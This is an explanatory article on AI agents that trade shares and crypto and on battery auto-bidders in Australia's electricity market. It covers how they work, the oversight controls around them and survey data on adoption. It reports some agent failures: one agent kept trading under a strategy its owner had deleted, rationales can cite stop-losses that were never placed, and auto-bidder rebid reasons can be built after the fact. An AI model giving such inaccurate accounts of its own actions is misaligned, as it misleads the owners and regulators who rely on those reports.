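# AI agents that trade and bid from start to finish: how they work and what oversight remains

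## What is a goal-driven trading agent, and who uses one?

A trading agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out trades or bids to meet a goal its owner has stated. Most combine a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, with software that lets the model read market data and send orders. The owner writes an instruction in ordinary language. The agent then looks up prices and news, chooses a strategy, places the orders and tracks the results.

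Computers have placed trades automatically for decades, but trading agents can work from less detailed instructions than those older systems. An owner can give an agent an outcome objective, which names a result, such as steady growth without losing more than a tenth of the money, and leaves every step to the software. Because the owner did not choose the steps, they can usually judge the agent only by the money it made or lost and by its rationale, which is its own written explanation of its trades.

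In 2026 these agents went from a tool for technically minded customers to a standard feature of a mass-market brokerage app. Banks and investment funds, which have far more experience with automated trading, mostly kept them out of trading decisions.

### Orders, positions and costs

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something. A market order is filled at the best price available at that moment, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and is filled only if someone meets it. The price a buyer offers is a bid, and the price a seller wants is an ask. A trader who buys at the ask and promptly sells at the bid loses the difference. In auctions, "bid" covers both offers to buy, such as an advertiser's bid for the chance to show an advertisement, and offers to sell, such as a power station's bid in an electricity market.

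Once an order goes through, the trader holds a position, meaning an asset or contract whose value moves with the market. Any profit or loss isn't final until the trader closes the position, usually with an opposite order.

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money the trader puts up for it. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows the rest of a $10,000 position has a leverage of 10. If the price rises 3%, the trader earns $300, which is 30% of their own money, and if it falls 3%, they lose the same amount. A 10% fall would use up the whole $1,000, but the lender or exchange closes the position before then. It requires the trader's remaining stake to stay above a small share of the position's value, and it closes the position by force when losses push the stake below that level, which is called liquidation. If the required share is 1%, liquidation comes after a fall of about 9%.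 A trader can therefore be right about next week's price and still lose nearly everything if the price falls far enough before then.

Traders quote fees in basis points (bp), or hundredths of one percent. A fee of 5 bp on the $10,000 position is $5, and closing the position costs about $5 more, so the two fees together take about 1% of the trader's own $1,000. With leverage L, a price change r and a fee f on each side of the trade, the return on the trader's own money is roughly L × (r − 2f). An agent that opened and closed this position twenty times in a week would pay about $200, a fifth of the stake, however good its forecasts were. Agents also cost money to run, because AI companies charge for the text that a model reads and writes.

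### Rules, models and goals

A fixed-rule algorithm follows steps that a person wrote in advance. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from a US brokerage whose app serves mainly small investors, gives the example of buying $100 of a certain stock whenever its price drops 2% or more in a day. Because the rule sets both the trigger and the amount, anyone with the price history could work out which orders should have been placed and compare them with the actual orders. Robo-advisers, the automated investment services that preceded agents, are similarly limited. According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), the customer answers a few questions and receives a preset mix of funds, which the service restores from time to time.

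A machine-learned trading model gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose the inputs, perhaps the last hour of prices and trading volumes, and a target to predict, perhaps the price change over the next ten minutes. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past data. Nobody can read a rule from those numbers as they can with the rule about 2% drops. The model's job is still narrow, because it turns the same kinds of input into the same kind of output each time. Ordinary code written by people usually sets the order size based on the prediction.

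An agent with an outcome objective has to work out what the job involves. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain" (a ticker is the short code for a stock). The customer has not specified which reports to read, what counts as little known, how many stocks to buy or how much to put in each. The News International gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility, the size of price swings, rises dramatically. One agent might measure volatility over a day and sell half the portfolio, while another might measure it over a month and sell a tenth. Both would be fair readings of the instruction, so the owner could not tell from the instruction alone which agent had made a mistake.

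Whether an agent is goal-driven depends more on the instruction than on the product, so the same software can fall at either end of this range. If a customer gives an agent the 2% rule, or tells it to hold 20% of the account in one stock and 80% in another, the agent has little left to decide.

Some cases are mixed. At the launch of its service, Robinhood (2026) gave the example of an active trader whose agent backtests a strategy (tries it on past data) and then trades with it, buying stocks after unusual falls and selling them when they recover. From then on, the trades may follow a rule as rigid as any algorithm's. But if the agent chose the details, such as how far a stock must fall and how long to wait, checking that the trades match the rule doesn't examine the choice of rule. Advertisers and electricity producers similarly rely on auto-bidders to set and revise bids for them.

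### How closely a person looks

Under per-trade approval, a person must confirm each order before the software sends it. The person sees what the agent proposes to buy or sell and can refuse. This is the closest form of review, but it takes time and attention. It also makes an agent much less useful for some purposes, such as acting on opportunities overnight, because each order has to wait until the owner wakes up.

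The owner can instead set limits in advance, such as a fixed pot of money, a maximum order size or a ban on certain assets, and let the agent trade within them. Nobody then reviews individual orders before they go out. The limits cap the damage, but the agent can still make a long run of bad trades within them.

In the loosest arrangement, the owner reviews the result and the agent's rationale only after the orders have gone through. The owner can then stop the agent or change its instruction, but cannot take back a trade.

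In practice, people combine these controls. An owner who switches off per-trade approval will normally keep the limits, and approval can apply to only some orders. The controls that The News International lists as increasingly standard include caps on order size, a ban on leveraged trades, and required approval before the agent sells long-term holdings.

Moving from close review to loose review can also be very easy. Robinhood tells customers who connect their own agents that they can review what the agent is about to do, but that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation. One sentence typed into a chat window may therefore be enough to switch a customer from approving trades to reading about them later. For the agents that Robinhood itself supplies, sources differ on the default setting. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, an undated product page,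 describes trade approvals as "turned on by default", while Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes confirmation as something users can opt for. The difference matters because many customers never change a default.

### Brokerage customers

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27, 2026. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside apps and services. A customer links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT and opens a separate account for it. The agent can spend only what the customer deposits there. According to Robinhood, the customer gets a notification for every trade, can follow a live feed of the agent's activity and its profit and loss, and can disconnect it with one tap. At launch, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood planned to add options, cryptocurrency,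 futures and other products.

The separation applies only to trading. Robinhood gives a connected agent read access to all of the customer's accounts there, including account numbers, balances and order history. An agent that can trade only in a $500 account may still see everything else the customer holds at the firm. This could help the agent judge, for instance, whether a purchase would leave the customer too exposed to one industry. It also means that whichever AI company runs the model receives detailed information about the customer's finances.

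Robinhood's example uses go well beyond placing single orders. A long-term investor might have an agent check for excessive concentration and correct it. An investor who believes in semiconductors might have one build a portfolio, watch for new companies and adjust the holdings at regular intervals. It is harder to establish what customers actually do. "Some people are setting up hypotheses, some people are doing rebalancing," the Robinhood executive Abhishek Fatehpuria told reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Rebalancing to a fixed mix is close to what robo-advisers already did, so some agentic accounts may not have an open-ended goal.

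Robinhood took a larger step at the end of September, when it began offering built-in agents that need no technical setup to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In the demonstration Roberts saw, a user named the agent, picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed instructions in plain English. Some instructions were single orders, such as buying $200 of Ford stock. Others were "Loops", which are standing tasks such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold, or running a strategy through the night. Robinhood's product page marks Loops as "coming soon", so customers may have had to wait for the most autonomous feature. The company planned to provide the cheapest model free until the end of the year and charge standard rates for the others.

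Although 29 million people have access, the best available measure of uptake is that over 150,000 customers, about half of one percent of the customer base, had opened agentic accounts by late September, a figure Roberts attributes to Robinhood. It reflects the more technical service from May, so it probably understates demand for an agent that takes a minute to set up. But some of those customers may not have funded their accounts or let the agent trade without approval.

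Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. This is probably not the number of trades. The article does not define "transacting", and 30 million a day across 150,000 accounts would be about 200 per account, which seems too many for customers who rebalance portfolios. The figure more plausibly counts every request that agents send, including price look-ups and balance checks, but that is a guess.

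Other brokers let customers connect their own agents but have not so far supplied a simple agent to a customer base this large. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as examples. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched its version in June 2026, allowing trading and payments within limits the user sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants that analyse portfolios and start trades, according to The News International. The firms have commercial reasons to continue. Robinhood's cryptocurrency revenue fell 55% in the third quarter of 2026, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026) lists agentic trading among the new business lines the company is looking to.

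Demand may be more uneven than the product launches suggest. In consumer research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 16% of consumers used AI to support their personal finances. They used it mainly to summarise, explain and compare, and seldom let it make the decision. Only 13% of all consumers would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and willingness fell as the AI's autonomy rose. The respondents were British consumers answering questions about finance in general, so the results apply only loosely to the self-selected traders on an American app. Still, they suggest that many people who welcome an explanation from an AI would not give it control of their account.

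### Banks, funds and other institutions

The most useful figures on institutions come from a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, which they published on October 26 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarizes the main results. The survey received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Of these, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

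Most of these agents do not act on their own. The survey sorted deployments by autonomy, and a firm could evidently report more than one type:

| What the agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

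Two percent of 105 firms is two firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code. The share of firms using agents for sensitive tasks, such as placing trades, sending payments and signing off decisions about customers, never exceeded 9%, even counting firms that only planned to start within a year. That is about nine firms at most, and some of them may have meant payments rather than trades.

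These percentages are shares of firms, so a small insurer counts as much as a global bank, and many of the respondents do little trading. The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants, not as a comprehensive assessment of the sector. Still, the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide for these limitations to explain.

In the same survey, 94% of firms had firmwide AI policies, standards or principles, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring of their existing systems and only around half reviewed them periodically, according to DIGIT. A firm without these checks has good reason to have a person approve orders before they are placed.

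A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This seems to conflict with the findings above, probably because "autonomy" can describe an agent that resets passwords or files documents within set rules. The British survey would place such an agent in its 46% row. Neither result implies that many firms let an agent decide what to buy.

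凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) reports that large US banks have been giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. The two reports are compatible, since an agent can work on a trading desk, preparing research for instance, without having the authority to trade. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) likewise found in late November that nearly half of the surveyed firms had generative AI in production, with limited autonomy.

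Traders at institutions expect this to last. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports two reasons, the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. A rogue agent, like a rogue trader, would take positions the firm never meant to hold, and at an institution those positions can be large enough to threaten the firm. Relationships matter because some trading happens outside open exchanges. Someone selling a very large block of bonds often has to know which dealers might buy it and which ones to trust not to reveal the sale before it is done.

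Traders' reasons for believing that machines cannot replace them have some merit, even though traders have an obvious interest in believing it. But those reasons apply much less to Robinhood's customers. A person buying $200 of Ford stock does not need a relationship with a dealer, and an agent that goes out of control in a separate, unleveraged account can lose only what that account holds. Robinhood's terms also make customers bear all the risk of the orders their agents place, whereas a bank that let an agent trade the bank's own money would bear any loss itself.

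## What happens between the instruction and the trade?

A trading agent works in turns. When a turn is triggered, software gathers information for a language model, the model responds with a decision, and more software either turns that decision into an order or blocks it. The agent then stays idle until the next turn. The operating layer handles everything except the model's decision. It consists of the settings, prompts, data, tools and limits around the model that shape its behaviour. The owner mostly acts before the first turn, by writing the instruction and choosing the settings.

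Much of the public detail comes from two systems built by one company, DX Research Group. In DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for the people who funded them. Its successor, DXAP, started in June 2026 and lets users create agents that trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, mostly in paper accounts with simulated money and live prices. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first system, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by the same researchers, covers both. The researchers work for the company, but they report losses and design faults as well as successes.

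### Waking up and reading the market

In Terminal Pro, software ran each agent about every five minutes. A DXAP agent runs every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or four hours, depending on its settings, and it can also create triggers that start extra runs in between. The model does nothing between runs. If an agent runs every four hours and has no triggers, the price could fall for nearly four hours before the model runs again. Any faster reaction has to come from an order or trigger already in place.

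Once a turn starts, the operating layer writes the prompt. Terminal Pro's prompts combined the owner's instructions with market data, the agent's holdings, its recent actions, notes from memory and the time. The software ranked the instructions, with strategies the owner had marked as high priority first, then medium-priority ones, then the owner's slider settings, and finally low-priority suggestions. The company set this ranking, which determined which of the owner's instructions should take precedence when two conflicted.

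The operating layer also chooses which part of the market to show the agent. DXAP agents can trade about 100 contracts, but their prompts list only nine "movers": the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three with the most trading. This list strongly affects what agents buy, but an owner who reads that an agent picked a rising coin may not know that the agent was shown a shortlist of rising coins.

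A language model does not remember its earlier calls, so continuity from one turn to the next also has to come from outside the model. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models directly output decisions to buy, hold or sell. The models produced different sequences of trades from identical data, even with the randomness setting at zero, and often reversed a trade they had just made. Adding past actions and minimum holding periods to the prompt did not fully stop the reversals. The researchers partly blame the missing memory, since the model judges each situation afresh and does not treat a position as a commitment.

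*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, recommends keeping the facts of the account separate from the model's text. Positions, open orders, cash and risk limits go in a record that the model can read, but only reports from the trading system can change. Without such a record, an agent might try to sell something it never bought because the model's text mistakenly includes the purchase.

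The facts can also be out of date. News arrives irregularly while prices change constantly, so a prompt may pair the current price with yesterday's story, and the price moves again while the model is working. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), an open-source framework for trading agents, addresses part of this problem by labeling each piece of data with the time it became available. If a source of portfolio data fails to refresh, the framework marks an error and leaves that source out of the totals, which makes the gap visible but leaves the totals incomplete.

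### From analysis to an order

The model can usually ask for more than the prompt contains. It does this with tools, which are functions that it calls by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance for a month of prices. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model then decides what to do next. Wu and colleagues describe the cycle with two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

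action = π(H(task, earlier actions, earlier results))

(result, new state) = W(old state, action)

Here π is the model, H is the software that builds its prompt, and W is the workspace that carries out each action and stores the records. The model chooses only the action, using only what H supplies.

DXAP gives the model ten tools and requires it to end each turn by calling one named finalize_turn. Terminal Pro allowed exactly one call per turn, to buy, sell or observe. Within such rules, the model decides which evidence to look for, how to weigh it and whether to trade. It also fills the gaps in the instruction. An owner who writes only "outperform" hasn't specified the permitted assets, an exit rule or a risk limit. Barton and colleagues argue that the software should prompt the owner for these before trading starts. It could also warn the owner about contradictions, such as an instruction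 to hold forever combined with a setting for short holding periods.

The owner influences the size of a trade through settings, some of which bind the model more strictly than others. Both DX systems have five 1-to-5 sliders, for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification. In Terminal Pro, the sliders became text in the prompt, which the model could weigh against other text. Code enforced the maximum trade size and maximum slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price), and blocked any order that exceeded them. But the owner could set the maximum trade size anywhere from 5% to 100%, and at 100% it hardly restricted anything.

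The model's decision has to become an order with a side, a quantity, usually a price limit, and a rule for how long it stays open. If the model gives a target, such as half the portfolio in ether, software has to compare it with current holdings and work out what to buy or sell. Xia and colleagues warn against tests that skip this step and assume that the agent trades instantly at the closing price.

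The order path, which is the software between the agent's decision and the market, can check an order before sending it. In Vibe-Trading, the model can only propose an order, and a gate checks it against the owner's mandate, which covers permitted instruments, order size, total exposure, leverage, daily activity and an expiry date. The agent's research cannot widen the mandate, however good it looks. Terminal Pro similarly let the agent's side of the system submit trades but not withdraw money or change the owner's settings. Under per-trade approval, the software would also wait at this point for the owner to confirm.

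### Filling, watching and closing

The market may fill an order completely, fill part of it or reject it. Sometimes no reply arrives, which is harder to handle because the broker may have accepted the order and only the reply was lost. If the agent assumes a $5,000 order failed and sends it again, it may end up with a $10,000 position. Wu and colleagues' software therefore treats such an order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before resending anything.

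Software can also treat a failure as a success. In one DXAP test, 14.9% of tool calls failed but the system that carried the messages reported them as successful, because the errors were inside messages that had arrived normally. Barton and colleagues now check the content of each reply as well as its delivery.

After the order fills, the model may close the position on a later turn, the owner may step in to close it, or the exchange may liquidate it. A bracket, a pair of standing orders that close the position at a fixed loss or a fixed gain, can act while the model is idle, but only if it has been placed. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened DXAP positions had no protective trigger, because the platform had hit a quota and its software did not try again. The rationale for such a trade could still have included a stop-loss that was never placed.

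Standing orders can also remain open after an agent is paused. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment in which 133 orders were still open in 46 accounts after the organisers paused the agents on October 11. Pausing an agent prevents new decisions, but a person or another program still has to cancel its old orders.

The operating layer keeps a log of each turn. In Terminal Pro, the log contained the full prompt, the model's response and reasoning, the tool call, the result of the checks, the holdings and the final outcome. The model may also write notes to its memory. Unlike the log, these notes go back into later prompts, so a mistake in one can affect later trades. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later.

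Agents also need to prune their memory, but this does not always work. About two-thirds of the 77,269 memory operations in DXAP were compactions, which are meant to shorten the notes, but 40% of the compactions made the file longer. Some designs sort memories by how long they should matter. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes FinMem, a 2023 system that puts daily news in a shallow layer, quarterly reports in an intermediate one and annual reports in a deep one. Xia and colleagues recommend that every summary keep a link to the original record, because a model can add details that were never in the log.

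### One model or several

In the simplest design, one model uses tools to do all the analysis and make the decision. The main alternative divides the work among several models, or several copies of one model with different prompts. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that many later systems follow, which imitates the departments of a trading firm.

AI agents fill every role in this process, so the final approval does not involve a person. Four analysts separately study company accounts, news, social media sentiment and price patterns, and each writes a structured report. Two researchers then debate the reports, one arguing for the investment and one against it, and a facilitator picks the stronger side after a set number of rounds. A trader uses the result to choose the timing and size of a trade. Three risk reviewers, one risk-seeking, one neutral and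 one cautious, argue over the plan, and a fund manager adjusts and approves it.

The agents use structured reports because details get lost or change when models pass information along in a long conversation. But dividing the work among them meant that one prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls, so the researchers tested only January to March 2024. In that backtest, the system gained between 23% and 27% on each of three stocks, including Apple, which lost about 5% over the same period. Its best Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns, was 8.2. The researchers call anything above 3 excellent and attribute their figure to a period with few pullbacks. A test of three stocks over three months is too small to show that the design makes money.

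Later systems changed how the roles interact. In their survey, Xia and colleagues describe FinCon, in which a manager oversees analysts and revises its investment beliefs between rounds of trading, and TradingGroup, in which agents also review their own past decisions. One system from 2026 uses a council of specialised agents that reassigns credit among its members as market conditions change. Xia and colleagues leave open whether such coordination improves trading compared with a single model given the same information and computing budget. A team that makes 11 model calls for each decision might do better than a single model simply because it uses more computation.

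Tests of individual roles give mixed results. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) found that a single agent handling every step had more variable results and deeper peak-to-trough losses than the full team in both markets tested. The paper attributes this to important steps getting lost in one long context. In *TrustTrade* (2026), adding a trader after the analysts greatly reduced the worst losses, but adding a risk manager after the trader brought no consistent benefit because the two did largely the same job. That experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a stronger one might do better in the role. Even so, a risk manager that is just another prompt can only advise against a trade and can't block it the way a limit in the order path can.

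Dividing work into roles can also make it hard to tell which model did what. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, the managers came from four model families, but they delegated research to a shared set of sub-agents, and about 60% of the sub-agents' turns ran on GPT-5.5. An owner who picks one company's model to manage the money could therefore be relying on research done by another company's model.

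Sometimes no language model is involved in the trades. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI news and economic analysts report to a coordinator, the coordinator sets the stock weights and the cash reserve, and fixed rules place the orders. When the system traded in a paper account, however, it ran on deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules that replace the models' judgments. The account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, though it had a larger fall along the way. Because the account ran on the fallbacks, its return is little evidence of how well the AI analysts perform.

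Zhang and colleagues propose taking the model out of the repeated loop. In their benchmark, the model writes a strategy as computer code, and an ordinary program runs it. The same code always makes the same trades on the same data, which removes the erratic reversals. However, this approach is less flexible, because the code reacts only to conditions that the model included.

### A trade with $10,000

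Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an account like DXAP's, sets the agent to run every hour and asks for growth at moderate risk. On one run, the model's input lists the cryptocurrency ether among the top gainers. The model chooses to buy an ether perpetual, a contract that follows ether's price and has no expiry date. The agent puts up $1,000 at 5 times leverage, the median in DXAP, which gives it a $5,000 position, or 2 ether at $2,500 each.

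The instruction does not mention $5,000, but the agent could reach that figure by reading "moderate risk" as losing at most 1% of the account, or $100, on any trade. If it plans to exit after a 2% fall, it can hold $100 / 0.02 = $5,000. With the same exit, a loss limit of 0.5% would give a $2,500 position, and a limit of 2% would give $10,000. An owner could reasonably call any of these limits moderate.

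With the position fixed at $5,000, leverage changes how far the price can fall before liquidation, but not the profit or loss in dollars. At 2.5 times leverage the agent would put up $2,000 instead of $1,000, and a 1% rise would still earn $50. If the exchange requires the remaining stake to be at least 0.4% of the position, or $20, it closes the position once losses reach $980, which happens after a fall of 980 / 5,000 = 19.6%, to $2,010. With leverage L and a required share m, liquidation comes after a fall of roughly 1/L − m, so at 2.5 times leverage the price could fall almost 39.6% before liquidation. DXAP uses isolated margin, which means that only the $1,000 behind this position is at stake, not the other $9,000.

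The 0.4% figure is a placeholder in DXAP's simulator. Barton and colleagues estimate that it makes the simulator liquidate positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid's real rules would. That suggests Hyperliquid would liquidate this position after a fall nearer to 10%.

The agent also attaches a bracket that closes the position at $2,450 (a 2% loss) or $2,600 (a 4% gain). Before fees, the trade loses about $100 or gains about $200. Fees of 5.5 basis points on each side cost $2.75 to open and about the same to close, which makes the net result a loss of $105.50 or a gain of $194.50. To break even, the agent has to reach the gain in about 35% of its trades (105.5 / 300).

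Luck alone comes close to that. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall at every moment, it will reach +4% before −2% one time in three. One gain of $200 then cancels two losses of $100, so the agent loses only the fees, an average of $5.50 per trade. The bracket limits the loss on one trade, but the agent still has to predict prices better than chance to make money.

The limits also depend on the orders filling at their prices. A stop-loss typically becomes a market order once the price reaches the chosen level. If ether dropped suddenly from $2,460 to $2,375, the order might fill near $2,375, for a loss of $250 instead of $100. DXAP's simulator leaves out both this slippage and funding, the regular payments between traders who hold opposite sides of a perpetual.

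If the price reaches the target, the owner might receive a short summary: "Bought ether at 5x leverage on strong momentum. Target reached. Profit: $194.50." The table compares that summary with the choices behind the trade.

| Choice | In this example | Who or what made it | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to look at the market | Every hour | Owner | No |
| Which assets to highlight | Nine "movers" out of about 100 contracts | Operating layer | No |
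| What to buy | Ether | Model | Yes |
| Why | Strong momentum | Model | Yes |
| What "moderate risk" means | Losing at most 1% of the account per trade | Model | No |
| Size of the position | $5,000, half the account's value | Model, within the owner's limits | No |
| Leverage | 5 times | Model, guided by the risk slider | Yes |
| Money at stake | $1,000, kept separate from the rest | Model (amount) and operating layer (separation) | No |
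| Liquidation price | About $2,010, probably higher on the real exchange | Exchange's rules, given the leverage | No |
| Exit at a loss | $2,450 | Model | No |
| Exit at a gain | $2,600 | Model | Partly: "target reached", without the price |
| Fees | $5.50 | Platform and exchange | Only as part of the net profit |
| What to remember for later turns | A note on the trade | Model | No |

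## How do agents bid in electricity and advertising auctions?

Auto-bidders make most of the bid changes for Australia's grid batteries and place many of the bids for online advertising. A typical battery auto-bidder combines machine-learned price forecasts with an optimiser, software that searches for the most profitable schedule within fixed limits. Most auto-bidders are not chatbots, but as with a trading agent, the owner sets a goal and some limits, and the software chooses the individual bids.

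Electricity is the more revealing of the two markets, because Australian law obliges sellers to give a reason every time they change a bid.

### Australia's five-minute market

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs an auction for every five-minute interval in the National Electricity Market (NEM), the wholesale market for eastern and southern Australia. According to a consultation paper from the Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2026), sellers divide their capacity among ten price bands, and AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets forecast demand, a process called dispatch. The most expensive accepted offer generally sets the price for every seller in the region.

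Suppose demand is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Wind and solar farms offer 500 MW at $0 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and coal plants offer 400 MW at $50. A battery offers 60 MW at $110 and another 40 MW at $250, and a gas plant offers 100 MW at $120. (All prices are in Australian dollars.) The operator takes all the wind, solar and coal, the battery's first 60 MW and 40 MW of the gas. The price is $120, so the battery earns $120 per MWh for power it offered at $110. Over five minutes, its 60 MW comes to 5 MWh, which earns $600.

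Sellers can change their bids, or "rebid", until gate closure, the deadline just before each interval. Band prices are fixed for the day, so a rebid moves quantities between bands, for instance by shifting the battery's 60 MW from the $110 band to the $250 band. A seller can rebid several times for the same interval, but only the last version before gate closure affects dispatch.

### From forecast to bid to rebid

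A battery operator makes money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. If the operator buys 100 MWh at $40 per MWh, the charge costs $4,000. If 15% of that energy is lost before it is sold, the remaining 85 MWh bring in $10,200 at $120 per MWh, a gain of $6,200. The operator needs a sale price of $40 / 0.85, or about $47 per MWh, to break even on the electricity alone. Battery wear and market fees raise the break-even price further.

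Selling above $47 is not always a good decision, because the battery can sell each unit of energy only once. A coal plant can base its bids on the cost of coal, but the cost of selling from a battery now is mainly the revenue it gives up by not selling later. The auto-bidder therefore has to plan many intervals together. In a simple version, it chooses how much energy to buy (c) and sell (d) in each interval t, given the forecast prices p:

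maximise the sum over t of pₜ × (dₜ − cₜ)

stored energy at t+1 = stored energy at t + 0.85 × cₜ − dₜ

A battery's stored energy cannot fall below zero or exceed its capacity, and the battery can charge and discharge only at limited rates. Owners add further limits, such as the maximum number of cycles the warranty allows or an energy reserve required by contract.

For example, a battery holds 85 MWh at 5:30 pm, when the forecast price is $120 per MWh for the whole evening. The auto-bidder offers 60 MW in the $110 band, and the operator dispatches it. At that rate, the battery would sell all its energy in 17 five-minute intervals. At 6 pm, with 55 MWh left, a new forecast puts the price at $300 from 7 pm. The software reruns the optimisation and moves the 60 MW to the $250 band, so the battery stops selling for the next hour. If the forecast is right and the price lasts 55 minutes, the remaining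 energy earns $16,500 instead of $6,600. If the price never rises that high, the battery has missed the chance to sell that energy at $120 between 6 and 7 pm.

Real systems repeat this cycle all day. Fluence (2026), which sells batteries and a bidding system called Mosaic, says Mosaic reads signals from the battery, plans its charging and discharging, and sends the operator a new bid every five minutes if anything needs to change. Each new bid can cover all the remaining intervals in the operator's planning period, because selling more at 6 pm leaves less to sell at 8 pm. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, which helps explain why Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) found that auto-bidders revise bids hundreds of times a day.

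Some of these changes have more to do with a battery's physical limits than with profit. Batteries also earn money by helping to keep the grid's frequency stable, and Tesla (2026), which sells a rival system called Autobidder, says this can drain or fill a battery unexpectedly. Unless the bid is updated, it may then offer energy the battery no longer has. Human traders could hardly keep up with these updates, and according to RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, a commentary that favours the technology, every large battery in the NEM uses some form of bidding software.

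The operator can also make a battery depart from its plan. WattClarity's *One example of why some batteries were charging during price spikes* reconstructs how the Capital battery in New South Wales came to charge when prices were high, which a battery owner would normally avoid. Its bid had moved 48 MW of charging into a $0 band. Flows on the network then shifted suddenly, and the operator's software made the battery charge because the extra demand relieved an overloaded part of the grid. In the next interval the battery's bidder, which was probably automated, declared all its charging capacity unavailable, and the battery's target fell to zero. An owner who saw only the loss might wrongly blame the forecast.

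### What a rebid reason can mean

The market's rules require a seller to send a brief, verifiable and specific reason with each rebid. The AER's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2024) gives the regulator's instructions for doing this. The table applies them to the 6 pm rebid in the example above.

| Field | What the seller enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | When the event behind the rebid happened | 18:00:00 |
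| Aware time | When the seller learned of it | 18:00:20 |
| Decision time | When the seller decided to change the bid | 18:00:25 |
| Category | P (plant), A (operator's forecast or dispatch), F (financial or commercial) or E (error) | A |
| Reason | Up to 500 characters, with old and new values where appropriate | Forecast price for 19:00 up from $120 to $300 |

The rules require the event time and the reason, and the AER requests the other three. Sellers must also rebid as soon as practicable after they learn of a change, because waiting gives competitors less time to respond. A seller that rebids shortly before the affected interval must keep a fuller record, made at the time of the decision, which the AER can ask to see. Software that revises its bid for the next interval every five minutes routinely makes these late rebids.

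The form suits a person who notices something, thinks about it and acts, but how well it suits software depends on how the software works. If an auto-bidder follows a rule such as "move 60 MW to the $250 band when the 7 pm forecast passes $250", the rule and the forecast together explain the rebid completely. An optimiser's rebid is harder to explain, because the optimiser takes in hundreds of numbers on every run, and the price forecast, the battery's charge and the demand forecast may all have changed since the last one. If the software reports the biggest forecast change as the reason, that change can be real and verifiable even though something else caused the rebid.

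An engineer could check whether a changed forecast caused a rebid by running the optimiser again with the old forecast and all the other inputs at their new values. If the rebid stays the same, the forecast did not cause it. This works only if the seller has kept the inputs, the settings and the exact version of the software.

The industry has doubts about these reasons too. In its submission *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), the Australian Financial Markets Association reports that a number of its members consider the reasons given by some auto-bidders inadequate for judging a bid's purpose. EnergyAustralia, one of the country's largest energy companies, warns in *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) of compliance risks when an optimiser changes a bid and the reason is constructed afterwards. It suggests that sellers keep a register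 of the conditions that trigger automated rebids. The register could serve as the record for routine cases, so that only unusual rebids would need their own notes.

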